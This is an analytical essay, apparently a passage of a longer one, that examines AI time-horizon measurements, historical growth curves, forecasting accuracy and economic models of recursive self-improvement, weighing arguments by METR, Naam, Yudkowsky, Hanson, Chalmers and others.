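In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". METR needs tasks that a system fails in order to estimate its horizon, and it was running out of them. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of them. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. As Lee points out, METR's 12-hour estimate for that model had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early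 2026 may have been a statistical artefact.

Most later estimates above 16 hours are converted from index scores. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 on Epoch's index. At four points per doubling, that score implies a horizon of nearly two days, but the four-point rule comes from models with horizons of 12 hours or less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available, based on Anthropic's internal index.

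Naam's own evidence, from late 2026, is about tasks that people actually gave to AI systems inside OpenAI and Google. He compares them with METR's results at an 80% success rate. METR usually uses a 50% rate, which the cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is too low to show reliable performance. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested GPT-5.5 on questions that a model must answer at once, without written reasoning, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a newer OpenAI model in the same way.

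| Tasks | System | Success rate | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 4 hours |
| Real tasks at OpenAI | in-house AI | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Real tasks at Google | in-house AI | 80% | 9 minutes |
| Answers without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 50% | about 3 minutes |
| Answers without written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 50% | probably 15–40 minutes |

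According to Naam, converting from Epoch's index overstates the length of OpenAI's real tasks 33-fold and Google's 41-fold. Some of the gap arises because METR times skilled outsiders who have never seen the project, and an expert on that project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which probably reflects how tidy the tasks are. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks all have automatic scoring, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests, so it is also an estimate.

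The growth rate also differs between kinds of task. For tasks done without written reasoning, the horizon doubled only about once a year from 2019 to April 2026, and the researchers' median forecast was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra probably passed seven minutes in September 2026, but the estimate is rough because its score was close to the test's upper limit.

METR has also tried measuring AI ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best two made the training only about 1% and 1.5% faster. These figures do not suggest an intelligence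 explosion, but they come from a single contest in which people had already heavily optimised the training.

### A few years beside 550 million

Brains and computers have such different doubling times that a single curve through both would have to rise faster than exponentially. Recent data on AI systems give little support for such a curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The doubling time has since shortened, as it would on a hyperbola. But on a hyperbola with b = 1, each doubling takes half the time left before the singular date. A doubling time of 89 days at the end of 2025 would have put that date in mid-2026, which passed without any AI system becoming able to do tasks of unlimited length. A smaller b would allow a later date, but a few years of noisy measurements aren't enough to determine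 b.

A single curve would also need a common scale for animals and AI systems, and even living people are hard to place on the Epoch index. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to place them, but calls putting humans and AI on one axis "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It uses four separate skills instead. A Cambrian worm can't take any of the tests, which leaves hardware comparisons such as Moravec's. Hardware is a poor guide to ability even among AI systems, since by Epoch's estimate better software cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about six every year.

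The recent record is a better test of whether the feedback loop that Tyler and Good described exists. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it called that share very uncertain.

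This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, AI's own contribution could be much smaller than METR's estimate.

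## What the curves share, and how well they have predicted

The longest of the eight records covers about fifty million times as many years as the shortest, and few of the eight are still speeding up.

| Record | Proxy | Time span | Best-supported shape | Recent direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major events | gaps between listed events | 4 billion years | hyperbola, at least on the lists | unclear | people list fewer old events |
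| Largest animal brains | brain mass, or brain size relative to body size | 550 million years | rising, growth law unknown | rising in a few groups only | animals chosen for being extreme |
| Human lineage | endocranial volume | 7 million years | faster growth in the last 2 million years | flat or falling | loose link between volume and ability |
| Stone tools | manufacturing steps | 3.3 million years | long flat stretch, then a late rise | measure fails once metal replaces stone | few early sites |
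| World economy | population and output | 12,000 years or more | growth rate rose at least twice | population growth slowing, output growth steady | early output figures come from rough population figures |
| Science | papers, patents, discoveries | 350 years | exponential for papers, unknown for understanding | papers still growing exponentially | counts mostly measure effort |
| Test scores | IQ points | a century | roughly linear, with bends | flat or falling in several countries | no true zero |
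| Computers and AI | transistors, index scores, time horizons | 80 years, or 7 for AI horizons | exponential | faster since 2024 | no agreed conversion into intelligence |

### Joining one proxy to the next

None of these records runs from the first brains to AI. To draw a single accelerating curve, a writer has to follow brain mass until people appear, then switch to population, then to economic output and finally to computing power. The doubling time drops at each switch, from tens of millions of years for the largest brains to 909 years for farming economies in Hanson's model and about two years for computer chips. Much of the acceleration therefore occurs at the switches, where nobody has measured the same quantity before and after.

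The timing of the switches between proxies adds to the apparent acceleration. The chart moves to population after human brains stop growing, then to output or computers after population growth slows. Always switching to the fastest-growing series produces an accelerating curve, even if each series grew at a constant rate and some have since stopped. Lineweaver's objection to choosing a trait because it is extreme today also applies to choosing a proxy because it is growing fast today.

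Switching between two quantities is legitimate when they do the same job and share a unit. Suppose hand weavers make 1,000 metres of cloth a year, doubling every 100 years, while power looms make one metre, doubling every 20 years. At first the total grows by 0.7% a year. After 249 years the looms have caught up, and the total grows by 2.1% a year. Cloth production has accelerated, although neither method's growth rate has changed. But the date when the looms catch up depends on the conversion rate between the two kinds of cloth. If a metre from the loom were worth only a thousandth of a metre woven by hand, the looms would take 498 years to catch up. Market prices provide that conversion rate for cloth, but there is no such price for converting grams of brain into economic output.

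The conversion can also change the rate of growth. If ability is proportional to a proxy raised to the power a, it takes 1/a times as long to double as the proxy. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, while chip density doubles about every two years. If ability grew with the tenth root of chip density, it would double every 20 years, and the acceleration from the economy to computers would disappear.

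No plausible exponent would do this for the older join, between hominin brains and farming economies. The doubling time Gingerich fitted to hominin brains, 1.7 million years, is almost 1,900 times that of farming economies. But brain volume is measured per person, while output is a total for everyone. If the chart showed only individual measures, it would flatten after the Ice Age, apart from a century of rising test scores. Using totals throughout would mean starting with the combined brain size of all the animals in the Cambrian seas, which the fossil record doesn't provide.

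### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

A single proxy with a fixed unit is much easier to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this works for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For every possible past date, they used only the six years of data up to that date to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the results with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

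Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost keeps falling from its new, higher level and doesn't return to the old trend line.

To make a forecast, they average the yearly changes over the past m years and extend that average t years ahead. This can go wrong in two ways. The shocks of the next t years add tK² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also off by about K/√m a year, which over t years adds t²K²/m. Together:

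squared error = K²(t + t²/m)

(They also include a correction that matters only when m is small.) For transistors, the cost fell by about 39% a year, K was 0.24, and the record contains 37 yearly changes.

| | 2 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, t | 2 | 20 |
| Uncertain drift, t²/m | 0.1 | 10.8 |
| Typical error in cost | factor of 1.4 | factor of 3.8 |
| The same, with squared error doubled | factor of 1.6 | factor of 6.6 |
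| The same, as an error in timing | 1 year | 4 years |

The fourth row is there because the real squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. A year of unusually slow or fast progress tends to be followed by another like it. An error of a factor of 6.6 makes the forecast only about four years early or late, because on this trend the cost falls about 22,000-fold in 20 years. The same calculation for solar panels, which got cheaper by about 10% a year, gives an error of 12 years. Dates are easier to predict when progress is fast compared with its random shocks.

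The record for AI time horizons is much shorter, at about seven years. With m = 7, t + t²/m is 2.6 for a forecast two years ahead and 77 for one 20 years ahead, and almost three quarters of the 77 comes from not knowing the trend well. The formula also assumes that the trend stays the same, but METR's doubling time has already shortened.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Their result therefore applies to technologies already known to be improving. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They also cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. These findings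 are good evidence for extending a steady exponential by a decade or so, but they don't support extending a hyperbola to its singular date, because Farmer and Lafond didn't test any hyperbolas.

Béla Nagy and colleagues had compared several forecasting rules on nearly the same data in 2013. Moore's law, in the broad sense of a cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year, roughly tied for first with Wright's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly with the forecasting horizon. A forecast twice as far ahead therefore has about four times the logarithmic error.

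*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1998 Moravec predicted that in the 2020s cheap machines would match his estimate of the human brain's computing power, 100 trillion instructions a second. He was right about the hardware. By 2025 a graphics card that sold for about $2,000 could do roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though an operation is not exactly the same as an instruction.

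The largest supercomputers had passed that speed 20 years earlier, but none could do the general intellectual work of a person. Moravec could reply that he expected progress once ordinary researchers had such machines, and AI did improve enormously in the 2020s. But companies trained the best systems on many thousands of chips, whose combined speed far exceeded his figure for one brain. His curve predicted computing power well, but it didn't show what computers would be able to do with that power.

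Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a personal computer to match it around 2020. In ordinary arithmetic, the $2,000 card of 2025 is still about 200 times too slow. Both men extended much the same hardware trend, but Moravec's forecast was right and Kurzweil's was wrong because they estimated the brain's computing power differently.

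Kurzweil's best-known predictions are for 2029 and 2045, so only his shorter-range ones can be scored so far. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of them and judged 127, or 86%, correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong assessed the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and rated fewer than half of those for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019 as true or mostly true. The two reviews covered different sets of predictions, but the gap also suggests that many were vague enough for the scorer's sympathies to affect the result. Accuracy fell from the ten-year predictions to the twenty-year ones, as one would expect from the work on technology costs. But many of the predictions were about products and habits, so they don't test his growth law very directly.

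The clearest failure is von Foerster's population curve, which stayed close to the real figures for decades but now predicts about 25 times the actual population.

### Past patterns against causes

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how to use history when something new may be about to happen. Hanson extends past patterns, as when he estimated the speed of the next growth mode from the earlier ones. He doesn't need a theory of how AI works to do this, but he has very few earlier changes to use and has to assume that AI belongs in the same group as them.

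Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that forecasters should look for underlying causes instead of analogies to past events. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron directly produces. If k is below 1, each neutron from outside leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, so the neutron level rises and then settles. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99.

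Fermi had a control rod pulled out in stages, and after each of the early stages the neutron level rose and then flattened. He had calculated that the next stage would raise the neutron multiplication factor, k, above 1, and he announced that this time the level would not flatten. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Anyone who knew only the graph would have expected it to flatten again.

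For AI, k would be the return from using better AI to improve AI. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, the result is something like ordinary economic growth. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it. If k is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expects a high value because people have never been able to put the gains from farming, science or computers into larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

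This makes Yudkowsky's argument hard to use in support of Tim Tyler's. Tyler treats past growth as evidence of what the feedback loop can do, which assumes that the loop is old. If the most important part of the loop is new, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, the old curves can't show how strong it will be.

Looking for causes is also difficult, because Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons and uranium, which was well enough to calculate k. He therefore proposes that each side write down its assumed returns as equations, so that historical evidence could at least rule some of them out. This is a sensible use of history, but it gives up on predicting the future by extending a curve.

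Hanson has also argued, in a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, that predicting far greater intelligence is not a very significant claim, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce it anyway. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that they would take too long. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, well short of the increase he has in mind, which is on the scale of the difference between a mouse and a person. Since then, scores in several countries have stopped rising, which strengthens his answer.

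### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

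The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already specifies a minimum gain for each generation, so McDermott's series doesn't fit its definitions. This reply keeps the argument valid, but Chalmers still needs evidence that the minimum would hold for long enough.

As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. A small increase in design ability can therefore lead to a much better design.

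Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that intelligence isn't the same as design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, so the example stops after one generation. And if Turing could do what almost nobody else could, perhaps his advantage in design ability wasn't small.

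These objections defeat the Turing example, but they don't show that the thesis is false. The falling research productivity in chips and drugs is better evidence against the thesis. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems cause it, regardless of who works on them.

He also calls sustained explosive growth an extraordinary claim, one so improbable at the outset that it needs very strong evidence. The best reply from defenders of the historical argument is that growth has sped up dramatically before, so another acceleration should be less surprising than it would be after a long history of steady growth.

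Past changes in growth mode make another one less surprising, but how much less depends on how one measures time. Hanson's model has two changes in about two million years, which gives about one chance in 10,000 of another in any given century. But output doubled about 26 times in that period, or about 13 doublings per change. At the recent pace of about five doublings a century, the chance becomes about one in three. Two events are too few to choose between these figures. The history does make it unreasonable to dismiss another increase in the growth rate as nearly impossible. It doesn't show that the increase would come from machine intelligence, or that it would carry intelligence many orders of magnitude beyond ours.

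### Measuring the feedback in AI research

A curve can rise quickly because a technology helps to improve itself, or because people keep putting more money and labour into it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to separate these causes. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training. Their condition multiplies three responses:

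return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, because multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The remaining response must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

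Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has so far come with a productivity gain of about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point, but the reported gain is very likely an overestimate.

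On these numbers, the three responses multiply to about 0.56, which corresponds to k below 1 in the reactor. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback can therefore more than double the effect of outside inputs but cannot sustain an acceleration by itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has been rising 1.9 times as fast is compatible with this limited feedback.

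The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs, though. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Needed per index point | Estimated per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| AI has only doubled productivity | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% |

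The tenfold rate is a recent estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and the doubling is the top of the range from METR's survey of technical workers. The last row is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain per point is increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. These are companies' reports about their own products, but both suggest stronger feedback.

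The feedback could also weaken again. If AI can't improve a process that uses half of a system's computing power, then eliminating all the other computation would only double the system's efficiency. AI research could therefore speed up and then slow down. More researchers, human or artificial, may also need more computing power for experiments, and some new algorithms help only in very large training runs. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

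Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI systems could improve rapidly at coding and optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but more slowly at most other work. An index of mostly easily checked tasks could then rise much faster than AI's usefulness in the wider economy.

The growth curve may not show when such feedback begins. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and it can be rapid without being self-amplifying. Improvements shared between organisations can also make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. More direct evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments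 and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on spending on AI labour.
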